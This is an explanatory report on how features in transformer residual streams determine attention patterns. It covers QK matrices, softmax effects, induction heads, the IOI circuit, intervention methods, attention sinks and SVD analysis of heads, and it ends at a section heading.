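# How internal features explain attention patterns in transformer language models

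## How an attention head chooses where to look

A transformer language model, the type of neural network behind systems such as GPT and Claude, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Much of the computation happens separately at each token position, but attention heads carry information from one position to another. For every position, a head computes weights that determine how much information to take from that position and each earlier one. To finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to bring the name "Mary" forward from a dozen tokens back, so some head has to put its weight on "Mary" rather than on "John" or "store".

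Anyone with access to a model's internals can record these attention weights. Explaining them is harder, and is a task for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into computations people can follow. One family of explanations starts from the properties of the text that the model represents at the attending position and at the position it attends to.

### The residual stream and its features

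At each position the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts out as a vector for the token itself. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and all the outputs so far. Attention layers, each with several heads working in parallel, alternate with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

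Interpretability researchers would like to split this sum by meaning, into features. A feature is a direction, or a low-dimensional subspace, of the residual stream that represents some property of the text, such as "this token is a first name" or "the word before this one was a title". Features rarely line up with single neurons. The usual explanation, also given in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), is superposition: a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

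The standard tool for extracting features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder has the same sparse form but learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, so that it can replace the layer. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with between 300,000 and 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku. People or other language models label the features by looking at texts that strongly activate them. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) criticises this procedure as subjective and often incomplete, a weakness shared by any explanation of attention in terms of features.

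### Queries, keys and the softmax

A head has four weight matrices, and two of them settle where it attends. $W_Q$ turns the residual vector $x_q$ at the reading position into a query. $W_K$ turns the residual vector $x_k$ at each position it could read from into a key. Queries and keys are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers ($d_{\text{head}}$), while the residual stream has hundreds or thousands. The dot product of query and key, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ to keep its size in check, is the attention score:

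$$s(q,k) = \frac{(W_Q x_q)^T (W_K x_k)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K.$$

The second form is useful here because it contains only two residual vectors and a single matrix between them, the QK matrix, with no separate query and key. The softmax function then converts the scores from each reading position into attention weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of these exponentials, so the weights from that position sum to 1. A head's attention pattern on a text is the full set of these weights.

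The other two matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, form the OV circuit. The head multiplies each $x_k$ by $W_V$, averages the results using the attention weights, multiplies by $W_O$, and adds the outcome to the residual stream at the reading position. So the QK matrix determines where the head reads, while the OV circuit determines what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. They imagine running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns fixed. If the model has only attention layers, the second run computes a linear function of the tokens, which is far easier to analyse.

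Much later work also froze attention patterns because it was convenient, and left the QK side unexamined. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt, freeze the patterns, so they capture the OV circuits but not the QK side. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", their model completes the acronym with "DAG", yet the graph gives the word "National" very little influence. They guess that "National" matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

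### A score is a sum over pairs of features

The attention score is bilinear: hold one of the two residual vectors fixed and it is linear in the other. Suppose an SAE has split both vectors into features,

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i f_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j c_j f_j + b + e_k,$$

where $a_i$ and $c_j$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, $f_i$ and $f_j$ are their directions, $b$ is a constant vector that the SAE always adds, and $e_q$ and $e_k$ are whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Substitute these into the score and multiply out:

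$$s(q,k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \Big[ \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, c_j \, \big(f_i^T W_{QK} f_j\big) \;+\; \text{terms containing } b,\, e_q \text{ or } e_k \Big].$$

This identity is central to the subject, and *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the basis of a method for real prompts. Each term belongs to one feature at the reading position and one feature at the position it reads from. The strengths $a_i$ and $c_j$ depend on the text. The factor $f_i^T W_{QK} f_j$ depends only on the weights, so it is the same on every text, and it can be positive, negative or close to zero. It will often be close to zero because the QK matrix has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, so most directions in the residual stream have little effect on any one head. A feature can therefore be very active at a token and still contribute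 nothing to a particular head's score there.

The identity is exact as long as the error terms are kept, but it may not be informative. A hundred active features at each of the two positions give ten thousand feature pairs, and if the error terms make up most of the score, a list of the largest pairs explains little. Because the terms sum to the score, one can add up the named parts and measure how much of the score they miss, as *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) points out for its own decomposition.

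A softmax turns a head's scores into its attention pattern, and this step changes what counts as an explanation. Suppose a head can read from three positions, which score 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which gives weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If a single feature pair supplies 3 of the first position's 4 points, removing it lowers that position's score to 1, and the weights become about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21.

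| | Scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| All terms present | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| Pair worth 3 removed from the first position | 1, 2, 1 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
| 3 points removed from every position | 1, −1, −2 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |

In the second row, the middle position's weight rises from 0.11 to 0.58 because a competing position's score drops by 3, while its own score stays the same. In the third row, every score drops by 3 and the pattern doesn't change. Adding an amount $c$ to every score multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, which the division cancels. The ratio of two attention weights is $e^{s_1 - s_2}$, which depends only on the difference between the scores. A feature pair can therefore be the largest term in a score and still not affect where the head attends, if it is equally large at every other position. Explaining an attention pattern thus requires explaining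 why the head attends to one token more than another. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of their method, which breaks down the scores at all positions but still requires manual inspection to find the terms that lower a competing position's score.

Many models add a fixed bias vector to every key. For a given query, this adds the same amount to the score at every position, so it cancels and should make no difference. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) proved this in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* and tested it on the language models RoBERTa and BART. They replaced the key biases with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5, ran 100 sentences through the models, and found that no value in the final layer changed by more than about 0.0001, which is rounding error. Random query biases changed some of RoBERTa-base's final values by up to about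 100. On a sentiment test, the larger RoBERTa kept its accuracy of 96.4% with random key biases but fell to 70.1% with random query biases.

The same asymmetry applies to features. A constant on the query side interacts with different features at different keys, so it does not cancel, and it can give a head a fixed preference for some features over others. On one prompt about an "Aunt Mary Sue", Kamath and colleagues saw the query-side bias term interact with general name features at the keys, which suggests that those heads favor names regardless of the query token.

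### Normalisation and position

Two parts of real transformer architectures complicate the identity, the first of which is normalisation. Before a head reads a residual vector, the model rescales it to a standard size. Elhage and colleagues show that nearly all of this operation is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which one can fold into the neighbouring weights. The remaining step divides the vector at each position by the spread of its entries. On a given text, the identity then holds with every term divided by the spreads at its two positions. The spread at the reading position divides all the scores equally, so it only makes the pattern sharper or flatter. The spreads at the key positions differ, so identical features can count for more at one token than at another. Removing a feature also changes the spread, which a term-by-term calculation with fixed divisors misses.

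The second is position. As written, the score doesn't depend on how far apart the two tokens are. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) adds this dependence by rotating the queries and keys. *RoFormer* (2021) introduced it, and *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes it as the most common choice for standard attention. RoPE groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate by one radian per token, and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of that. The dot product then depends on the two positions only through the distance $\Delta$ between them, and the score becomes $x_q^T W_Q^T R_\Delta W_K x_k / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $R_\Delta$ is the rotation for that distance.

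The sum over feature pairs still works, but with a different QK matrix for each distance. The same two features can raise the score at three tokens apart and lower it at thirty. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) puts the difficulty this way: queries and keys under RoPE mix information about which features are present with information about relative position. Even the cancellation of the key bias fails, because the rotation turns a constant vector by a different angle at every position. (RoBERTa, BART and GPT-2 do not use RoPE.)

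### Composition: when an earlier head sets up the match

A feature at one token may carry information that an earlier head copied from other tokens, and a later head's query or key can depend on that feature. When a later head uses an earlier head's output, Elhage and colleagues call this composition. They distinguish three types by whether the output feeds the later head's query (Q-composition), its key (K-composition) or the values it copies (V-composition). Only Q- and K-composition affect where the later head attends.

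Induction heads are the standard example. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability that this token comes next. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it attends from the second "cat" to "sat" and raises the probability of "sat". No single head can do this alone, because nothing in the word "sat" matches "cat". A previous-token head in an earlier layer first adds the information that the preceding token was "cat" to the residual stream at "sat". The induction head's QK matrix then gives a high score when a query-side feature for the current token is paired with a key-side feature for the same token as predecessor. The attention weights must sum to 1 even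 when the context contains no such match, and in the small models of Elhage and colleagues the head then attends to the first token.

The induction head attends from "cat" to "sat" because a previous-token head moved a feature to "sat" from the token before it. The induction head's attention pattern doesn't show that step, so someone who looked only at the pattern might conclude that the head responds to verbs, or to something about "sat".

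Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning (the improvement in prediction as the context grows) in small attention-only models, but mainly correlational evidence in large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from somewhat bigger models on a synthetic task. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse, while removing equally many other heads at random had little effect. The basic mechanism seems simple. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used a minimal task and a modified transformer to prove that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters, and they observed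 that three of those dimensions account for an induction head's emergence. But Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in larger models also match tokens that are merely similar. If so, we would want to know which features count as similar.

The other standard example is the sentence about Mary and John. Completing it with "Mary" is the task of indirect object identification (IOI), and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, does it. They found a circuit of 26 heads, whose core works in three stages:

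1. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) attend from the final "to" back to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and pass this information on to the final position.
3. Name-mover heads, also at the final position, attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name into the prediction.

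The second stage affects the third through Q-composition. The inhibition heads write into the residual stream from which the name movers compute their queries, and this lowers the score of "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by patching only the path from the inhibition heads to the name movers' queries. They replaced the inhibition heads' output along that path with its value on prompts containing three unrelated names, and the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". Further experiments separated two signals in the inhibition heads' output, one for the identity of the repeated name and a stronger one for its position. Together, the two signals accounted for the whole average difference in attention between the two names.

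Wang and colleagues measured performance by the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name. By this measure, the circuit alone reproduces 87% of the full model's performance, but it is still incomplete. When they disabled every name-mover head, the gap shrank by only 5%, because backup heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. Researchers still use the task as a test case, most recently in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which compares prompts that GPT-2 small gets right with prompts it gets wrong.

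The circuit shows which heads feed which, but reveals much less about what their QK matrices match. Wang and colleagues did not check whether a duplicate-token head's QK matrix responds to two copies of the same token, and they list the inhibition heads' attention patterns among the things they do not understand. Three years later, Franco and Crovella (2025) wrote in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* that little work had yet tied low-dimensional features to the attention mechanism itself. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and a graph with frozen attention traces the answer to the earlier "Sally". The model wrote "Sally" because a head attended to that earlier word. The graph does not explain which features, at the second "Aunt" or the earlier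 "Sally", made the head attend there rather than to another word, and finding them requires another method.

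## What shows that a feature drives attention and does not merely accompany it

Suppose someone proposes that a head attends to the earlier "Sally" because of a first-name feature there. The feature may raise the head's score for that token, or it may just be active at the same token as whatever does. To find out, one has to change the feature and see whether the attention changes too. The result can depend on how the feature is changed and which parts of the model receive the change, so experiments that sound alike can test quite different claims.

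An older dispute sounds similar but is about whether attention weights explain a model's outputs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces its history. Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that attention distributions very unlike the learned ones could produce identical predictions, so the pattern a model uses need not be the reason for its answer. In Kadem and Zheng's summary, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that an explanation can look plausible to people without being faithful to the computation, and that researchers should judge plausibility and faithfulness separately.

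That dispute is about whether attention explains a model's output, while this report is about what explains the attention itself. A head could attend to "Sally" purely because of a name feature, even if the head's output had no effect on the next token. Jain and Wallace's objection would then apply to the head, but the name feature would still explain why it attends to "Sally".

### What a correlation leaves open

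A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property of the text from a model's activations. If a probe can tell first names from other words using the residual stream, the stream contains that information. The head may still not use it, since its keys depend on only a small part of the stream (at most 64 of 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small). The probe has its own weights, so it can rely on a direction that $W_K$ maps to zero.

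A feature that is active wherever a head attends is a better candidate, but it too may only accompany the attention. Names tend to recur within a text, so a head that attends to repeated tokens will often attend to names, and a name feature will be active nearly every time. A feature found in a later layer at the query position may also be a result of the attention, because the head's output changes the residual stream there.

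A large term in the sum over feature pairs is stronger evidence than either, because it is calculated from the head's own weights. But the calculation holds everything else fixed, and the term may be equally large at every other token.

### Ways to change a feature

Ablation removes a feature, either by setting its strength to zero (zero ablation) or by setting it to its average over many texts (mean ablation). Kadem and Zheng note that mean ablation is less likely to produce activations that never occur in normal operation. Zero ablation removes the feature's whole contribution, including any part that is the same on every text, while mean ablation keeps that constant part and removes only the variation.

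Steering adds to a feature's activation or scales it, as Kamath and colleagues do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If adding a name feature at the token "store" draws a head's attention there, the feature is sufficient to attract that head, at least at that strength. This doesn't show that the head relied on the feature in the original text.

All of these edits are harder to interpret when features overlap, as they must if a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Take two features with unit directions $f$ and $g$ and a cosine of 0.6 between them. A head reads only along $f$: for the current query, $x_q^T W_{QK}/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}} = 2f^T$. At the key position the residual vector is $x_k = 3f + 3g$, so the score is

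$$2f^T(3f + 3g) = 2\,(3 + 3 \times 0.6) = 9.6.$$

| Edit at the key position | Resulting vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3f + 3g$ | 9.6 |
| Add one unit of $g$ (steering) | $3f + 4g$ | 10.8 |
| Set $g$ to an average strength of 1 | $3f + g$ | 7.2 |
| Subtract $3g$ | $3f$ | 6 |
| Project out the whole $g$ direction | $3f - 1.8g$ | 3.84 |

The last two rows both look like "removing $g$", but they give different scores. The vector's projection on $g$ is $3 + 3 \times 0.6 = 4.8$, of which 1.8 comes from $f$. Projecting out the direction therefore also removes part of $f$, and overstates $g$'s contribution as 5.76 points instead of 3.6. Subtraction avoids this error but requires knowing how strong $g$ is, which usually means trusting an SAE, while projection requires only the direction.

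The head reads only along $f$, but $g$ still raises the score because it overlaps with $f$. We can't tell from the experiment whether the model benefits from this or whether it is a side effect of packing many features into one stream.

Patching takes the replacement value from another prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with landmarks. One runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the activation of some component, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably carries information about the landmark. A subspace swap does the same for only part of an activation. If the columns of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the patched vector is

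$$x_B + PP^T(x_A - x_B),$$

where $x_A$ comes from the other prompt. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* applies such swaps to Llama models. In the example above, suppose the other prompt gives $x_A = 3f$. The prompts then differ only in $g$, and a swap along $g$ subtracts exactly $3g$, so the score falls to 6. Well-matched prompts thus avoid the error that projection makes.

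Distributed alignment search (DAS), from Geiger and colleagues, learns the subspace. The researcher states a hypothesis as a small causal model, for instance that some variable holds the position of the repeated name and that the answer depends on it. The causal model implies what the language model should output if that variable took its value from another prompt. With the language model's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts $P$ until swaps along $P$ produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. The usual score is the share of prompt pairs on which the output matches the prediction. Causal abstraction is the general name for matching a network to a simpler causal model in this way.

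### Who reads the edit, and what to measure

An edit to the residual stream reaches every later layer. If a head several layers later then attends to different positions, it may have read the feature directly, or it may be reacting to something else that an intermediate head wrote after reading the feature. A narrower edit changes only the copy of $x_k$ that one head uses to compute its keys, or the copy of $x_q$ that it uses to compute its queries. The head's values and the rest of the model still receive the original.

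If editing the feature only in the head's input shifts the attention, the feature affects the head directly. If the attention shifts only when the edit also reaches other components, the feature acts through them. Wang and colleagues made the narrower kind of edit on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, patching only the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name mover heads' queries.

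Editing a feature can change the attention score, the attention weight and the model's output. A changed score shows that the head uses the edited direction, though the weights don't change if the scores at all positions shift equally. Saying that a feature "drives attention" ordinarily means that editing it changes the weights. A changed output is the least direct evidence and may have nothing to do with attention, because a feature can also affect the output through the OV circuit and the MLP layers.

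Running the same edit again with all later attention patterns frozen at their unedited values can separate these routes. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, did this across 78 tasks in six models with up to a billion parameters. They swapped the entire residual vector at one position and layer at a time, for thousands of such sites. With attention frozen, the swaps kept 90% of their summed effect on the output. In these tasks at least, most of the swaps' effect therefore didn't depend on changing where the heads attend, so a changed output alone is little evidence that an edit acted through attention.

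Any edit might have some effect, so the result needs a comparison. The most common control is to edit a random subspace of the same rank. The edit should also be the same size, since a large push in almost any direction can disturb a model. In a 768-dimensional stream, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with $f$, so subtracting three units along it would change the score of 9.6 by about 0.2, compared with 3.6 for $g$. This control is fairly easy to beat, because a random direction barely overlaps with anything the model uses. Removing a different feature that is equally active at the same token is a harder and more informative test. Freezing the other heads is a further control, because it stops them from passing on the edit's effects.

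### A worked case: the first-token sink

In many heads, tokens throughout a text put much of their attention weight on the first token, whatever it is. This is called an attention sink. It is probably the most thoroughly tested attention pattern, but researchers still disagree about its cause.

Much of the argument is about massive activations, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, a few entries of the residual stream reach around 2,000, while the median is about 0.2. These large entries are in the same two coordinates on every text, and occur only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Attention concentrates on those tokens from the layer where the massive activations appear.

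Sun, Chen and colleagues set these few massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.47 to infinity on one corpus, and its average accuracy on five question sets fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did no damage. Fixing the massive activations at their mean left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. The model's performance evidently depends on these activations being present but little on how they vary, so they behave like a constant bias.

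These interventions showed that massive activations matter to the model, but not that they cause the sink, because the researchers measured perplexity and accuracy and only observed the link to attention. The same researchers came closer with a retraining experiment in which they gave each head of a GPT-2 model an extra learnable key and value. The trained model performed equally well and had no massive activations, which suggests that the activations normally serve a function in attention.

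The collapse after zeroing also depends on the model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeats both edits, zeroing and mean ablation, on many more models. Zeroing raised perplexity from 5.13 to about 9,000 in LLaMA-2-7B and from 10.9 to 110 in Falcon-7B, but only from 4.9 to 5.3 in Falcon-2-11B, and barely changed it in OPT-6.7B. Mean ablation was nearly harmless in all four.

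A few huge entries in a token's residual vector attract attention indirectly, through the direction of the token's key. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key is shorter than other keys, but attracts attention because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains this by normalisation. Dividing the residual vector by its overall size reduces the huge entries to a moderate range and leaves the others close to zero, so the head receives almost the same vector at such a token in every text. The resulting keys occupy only one or two dimensions. Sinks appear in the heads whose queries lie closer to these fixed keys than to the keys of ordinary tokens.

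The most direct causal evidence comes from *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026), which measured attention itself. In layers 4 to 11, the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of a 40-token text to the first token was 0.563. The paper attributes much of this to GPT-2's constant query bias. The first MLP layer turns the first position's embedding into a vector with very large entries, and the key weights map that vector onto roughly the direction of the query bias. The dot product of the resulting key and the bias raises the first token's attention score by the same amount for every query.

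| Intervention in GPT-2 | Share of the sink that remains |
|---|---|
| Zero the first token's word embedding | 99.7% |
| Give the first token the second position's embedding | 3.0% |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 6.2% |
| Zero all query biases | 44.7% |
| Zero the key weights for the three massive coordinates | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 100.0% |

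The first two rows show that the heads respond to the token's position, not its identity. The intervention in the fifth row removes the massive entries only from the keys' input and leaves them in the residual stream for the values and MLP layers. This eliminates about a third of the sink, while the random control eliminates none, so in GPT-2 the massive entries drive part of the attention to the first token.

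This circuit can't be universal. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that each of its components is missing from some models that still have sinks. Many models, for example, have no query bias. Sinks don't need massive activations either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different architectures. With the standard normalisation, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink ratio, which measures how widespread sinks are, was 46.0%. Adding a second normalisation after each block and applying the first only to queries and keys cut the largest activation to 92, but the sink ratio was still 42.0%. A gate that let the model scale down each head's output depending on the current text cut the ratio to 6.4% without changing perplexity. This suggests that heads attend to the first token when there is nothing useful to fetch.

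Massive activations may still contribute to the sinks of an ordinary Llama, despite the results from the retrained models, because a model that can't form them during training may develop sinks another way. Several papers trace sinks to massive activations. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) does so in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters and supports this with ablations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) locates the origin of these activations in one layer and treats the constraint on attention as a later consequence.

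*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* questions whether massive activations are the main cause of attention sinks, and argues that both limit how much information tokens mix. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) had proposed that purpose for sinks in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* According to Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, the sink arises in a two-block circuit that needs only the rule that tokens can't attend to later ones, and no information about meaning.

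Researchers even disagree about the step before attention, in which an MLP layer produces massive activations. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that an assumption Sun, Canziani and colleagues make about this step holds approximately in only one of six models. Mao and colleagues trace massive activations to a single input coordinate. When they fed random vectors into the relevant layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B, massive activations appeared if the largest value was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in any of the other coordinates they tried. Current evidence seems to best support the view that massive activations are one way to give the first token a nearly constant key, that many pretrained models use this method, and that the circuit differs between architectures.

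### How interventions mislead

Swapping one subspace of an activation between prompts can produce an effect that never occurs when the model runs normally. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first differs between prompts A and B, but no later part of the model uses it. The second affects the output, but has the same value on both prompts. Swapping the whole activation therefore leaves the output unchanged. But if the prompts differ by $(1, 0)$, swapping only the component along the diagonal between the two coordinates moves the activation by $(0.5, 0.5)$. This changes the second coordinate and therefore the output, even though this part of the model carried no usable difference between the prompts.

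DAS searches for directions with a large effect, so it can easily find such a diagonal. Makelov and colleagues used it on the IOI task and found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, even though that layer contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem than the inside of an MLP layer, where many directions have no effect on the layer's output. They also found a direction for the name's position that passed further tests.

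Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute Makelov and colleagues' interpretation, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note. The same mathematics can also be described as a component containing two subspaces that both carry the variable and whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because such pairs would then have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two parts of a circuit.

The illusion applies to attention scores too. Let $a = W_{QK}^T x_q / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ be the direction a head reads at the key position, and $\delta$ the difference between the two prompts' residual vectors there. Ignoring normalisation, swapping the whole vector changes the score by $a^T\delta$, while swapping only along a unit direction $d$ changes it by $(a^Td)(d^T\delta)$. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the best choice of $d$ gives

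$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(a^T\delta + \lVert a\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\right).$$

If $a^T\delta = 0$, swapping the whole activation does not change the head's score. But with $\lVert a\rVert = 2$ and $\lVert\delta\rVert = 4$, swapping only the component along a learned direction can still raise the score by 4, which multiplies the position's attention weight relative to any other by $e^4 \approx 55$.

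Tanyel and Ayvaz found that swapping only the direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) had a larger effect than swapping the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. In one example, where Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a film review, swapping the whole residual vector at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the entire review did, while swapping the DAS direction moved it 86% as far. Freezing attention removed nearly all of the direction's additional effect in that example, and 58% of the additional effect summed across all sites.

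Distributed alignment search (DAS) seems to overshoot mostly because of its training objective. At the last residual vector before the output, swapping the whole vector has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. DAS typically overshot that effect by a factor of 1.6 to 3.0, depending on the model. When DAS was trained to match the true effect instead, its typical error was 3%.

The whole swap is therefore a useful but strict benchmark for any learned subspace. If two prompts differ in one feature that raises an attention score and another that lowers it, the two effects may cancel and leave the score unchanged, even though the head uses both features. Prompt pairs that differ in only one respect make such cancellation less likely.

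The opposite error is to miss a feature or head that matters because the rest of the model compensates for its loss. This is called self-repair, and the backup name movers in GPT-2 are an example. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) showing that such dormant backups can make patching fail to detect important components in large models. Kadem and Zheng explain that if two heads do the same job, removing either has little effect but removing both has a large one, so neither head has a fixed importance of its own. Removing suspected duplicates together helps. For questions about attention, a simpler safeguard is to measure the attention score in the same head whose query or key was edited, because later heads can't alter that score even if they compensate for a change in the output.

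Edits can also create activations that the model never produces by itself. This may partly explain the collapse after zeroing massive activations, because later layers receive a first token unlike any they received in training. If so, the damage doesn't measure what the activations normally contribute. Mean ablation and patching stay closer to natural values, though a subspace swap still combines parts of two prompts into a vector that neither prompt would produce. Grant and colleagues (2026), whom Tanyel and Ayvaz cite, show that such unnatural states can activate hidden pathways. Agreement between several kinds of edit is reassuring, as is an effect that grows smoothly from small changes.

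A more fundamental objection concerns what counts as finding a variable in a network. DAS looks for the variable in a linear subspace, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the maps between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. We would then learn nothing about the network from a successful match, because the map itself could compute the variable.

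*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the approach, including its restriction to linear representations. Small networks trained to repeat sequences have non-linear representations, but at the time nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. This defence is empirical, so a counterexample could overturn it.

Treating features as linear directions is better justified for attention than for most of the model. After normalisation, a head computes its queries and keys by multiplying the residual vector by fixed matrices, so a property of the text can affect an attention score only by moving that vector along directions that change the queries or keys. The architecture imposes this restriction to linear subspaces at the head's input, regardless of how an earlier layer encoded the property.

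## What theory and a head's weights alone reveal

A head's query and key weights are the same on every text, so researchers can study which directions could affect its attention without running the model. But the QK matrix is hard to interpret directly. In GPT-2 small it has 768 rows and 768 columns, or about 590,000 entries, and a single entry tells researchers little because features rarely line up with single coordinates of the residual stream.

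### The QK matrix as a list of paired directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple terms. For a QK matrix and the attention scores it produces, this gives

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{n} \sigma_n\, u_n v_n^T, \qquad s(q,k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{n} \sigma_n\,(u_n^T x_q)(v_n^T x_k).$$

Each term has a query-side direction $u_n$, a key-side direction $v_n$ and a non-negative strength $\sigma_n$, called the singular value. The $u_n$ are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and so are the $v_n$. Because the QK matrix has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, a GPT-2 head has only 64 such terms.

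Suppose a pair has strength 5, the residual vector at the reading position extends 2 units along $u_n$, and the one at the key position extends 3 units along $v_n$. The pair then adds $5 \times 2 \times 3 / \sqrt{64} = 3.75$ to the score. It adds the same 3.75 if the two projections are −2 and −3, and subtracts 3.75 if only one of them is negative. A single pair can therefore make a head attend from names to names and from verbs to verbs, but not from names to verbs or from verbs to names.

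The singular vectors are also better defined than the coordinates of queries and keys. In a model without rotary position embedding (RoPE), multiplying $W_K$ by any invertible matrix $A$ and $W_Q$ by the inverse transpose of $A$ would change the queries and keys but leave the QK matrix and all the attention scores the same. Single coordinates of a query therefore have no fixed meaning. The singular vectors would not change, because they depend only on the QK matrix. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses the singular vectors to label heads automatically, and *SVD-Attention* (2026) examines whether real inputs use all of a head's singular vector pairs.

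But singular vectors needn't be features. Suppose a head attends from feature $f_1$ to feature $g_1$ and equally strongly from $f_2$ to $g_2$, so that $W_{QK} = f_1 g_1^T + f_2 g_2^T$. If the two query-side features have a cosine of 0.2, and so do the two key-side features, the query-side singular vectors point along $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$, with singular values 1.2 and 0.8. Each mixes the two features, and $f_1$ has a cosine of only 0.77 with the closer one.

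If the features are exactly perpendicular and one pair is stronger, the SVD returns the features themselves. If the pairs are instead equally strong, the SVD is not unique, and mixtures of the features fit just as well. So singular vectors can match several features at once only if those features are nearly perpendicular and the head responds to them with different strengths. Neither condition obviously holds in a model that packs more features into the residual stream than the stream has dimensions.

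### Why training might align singular vectors with features

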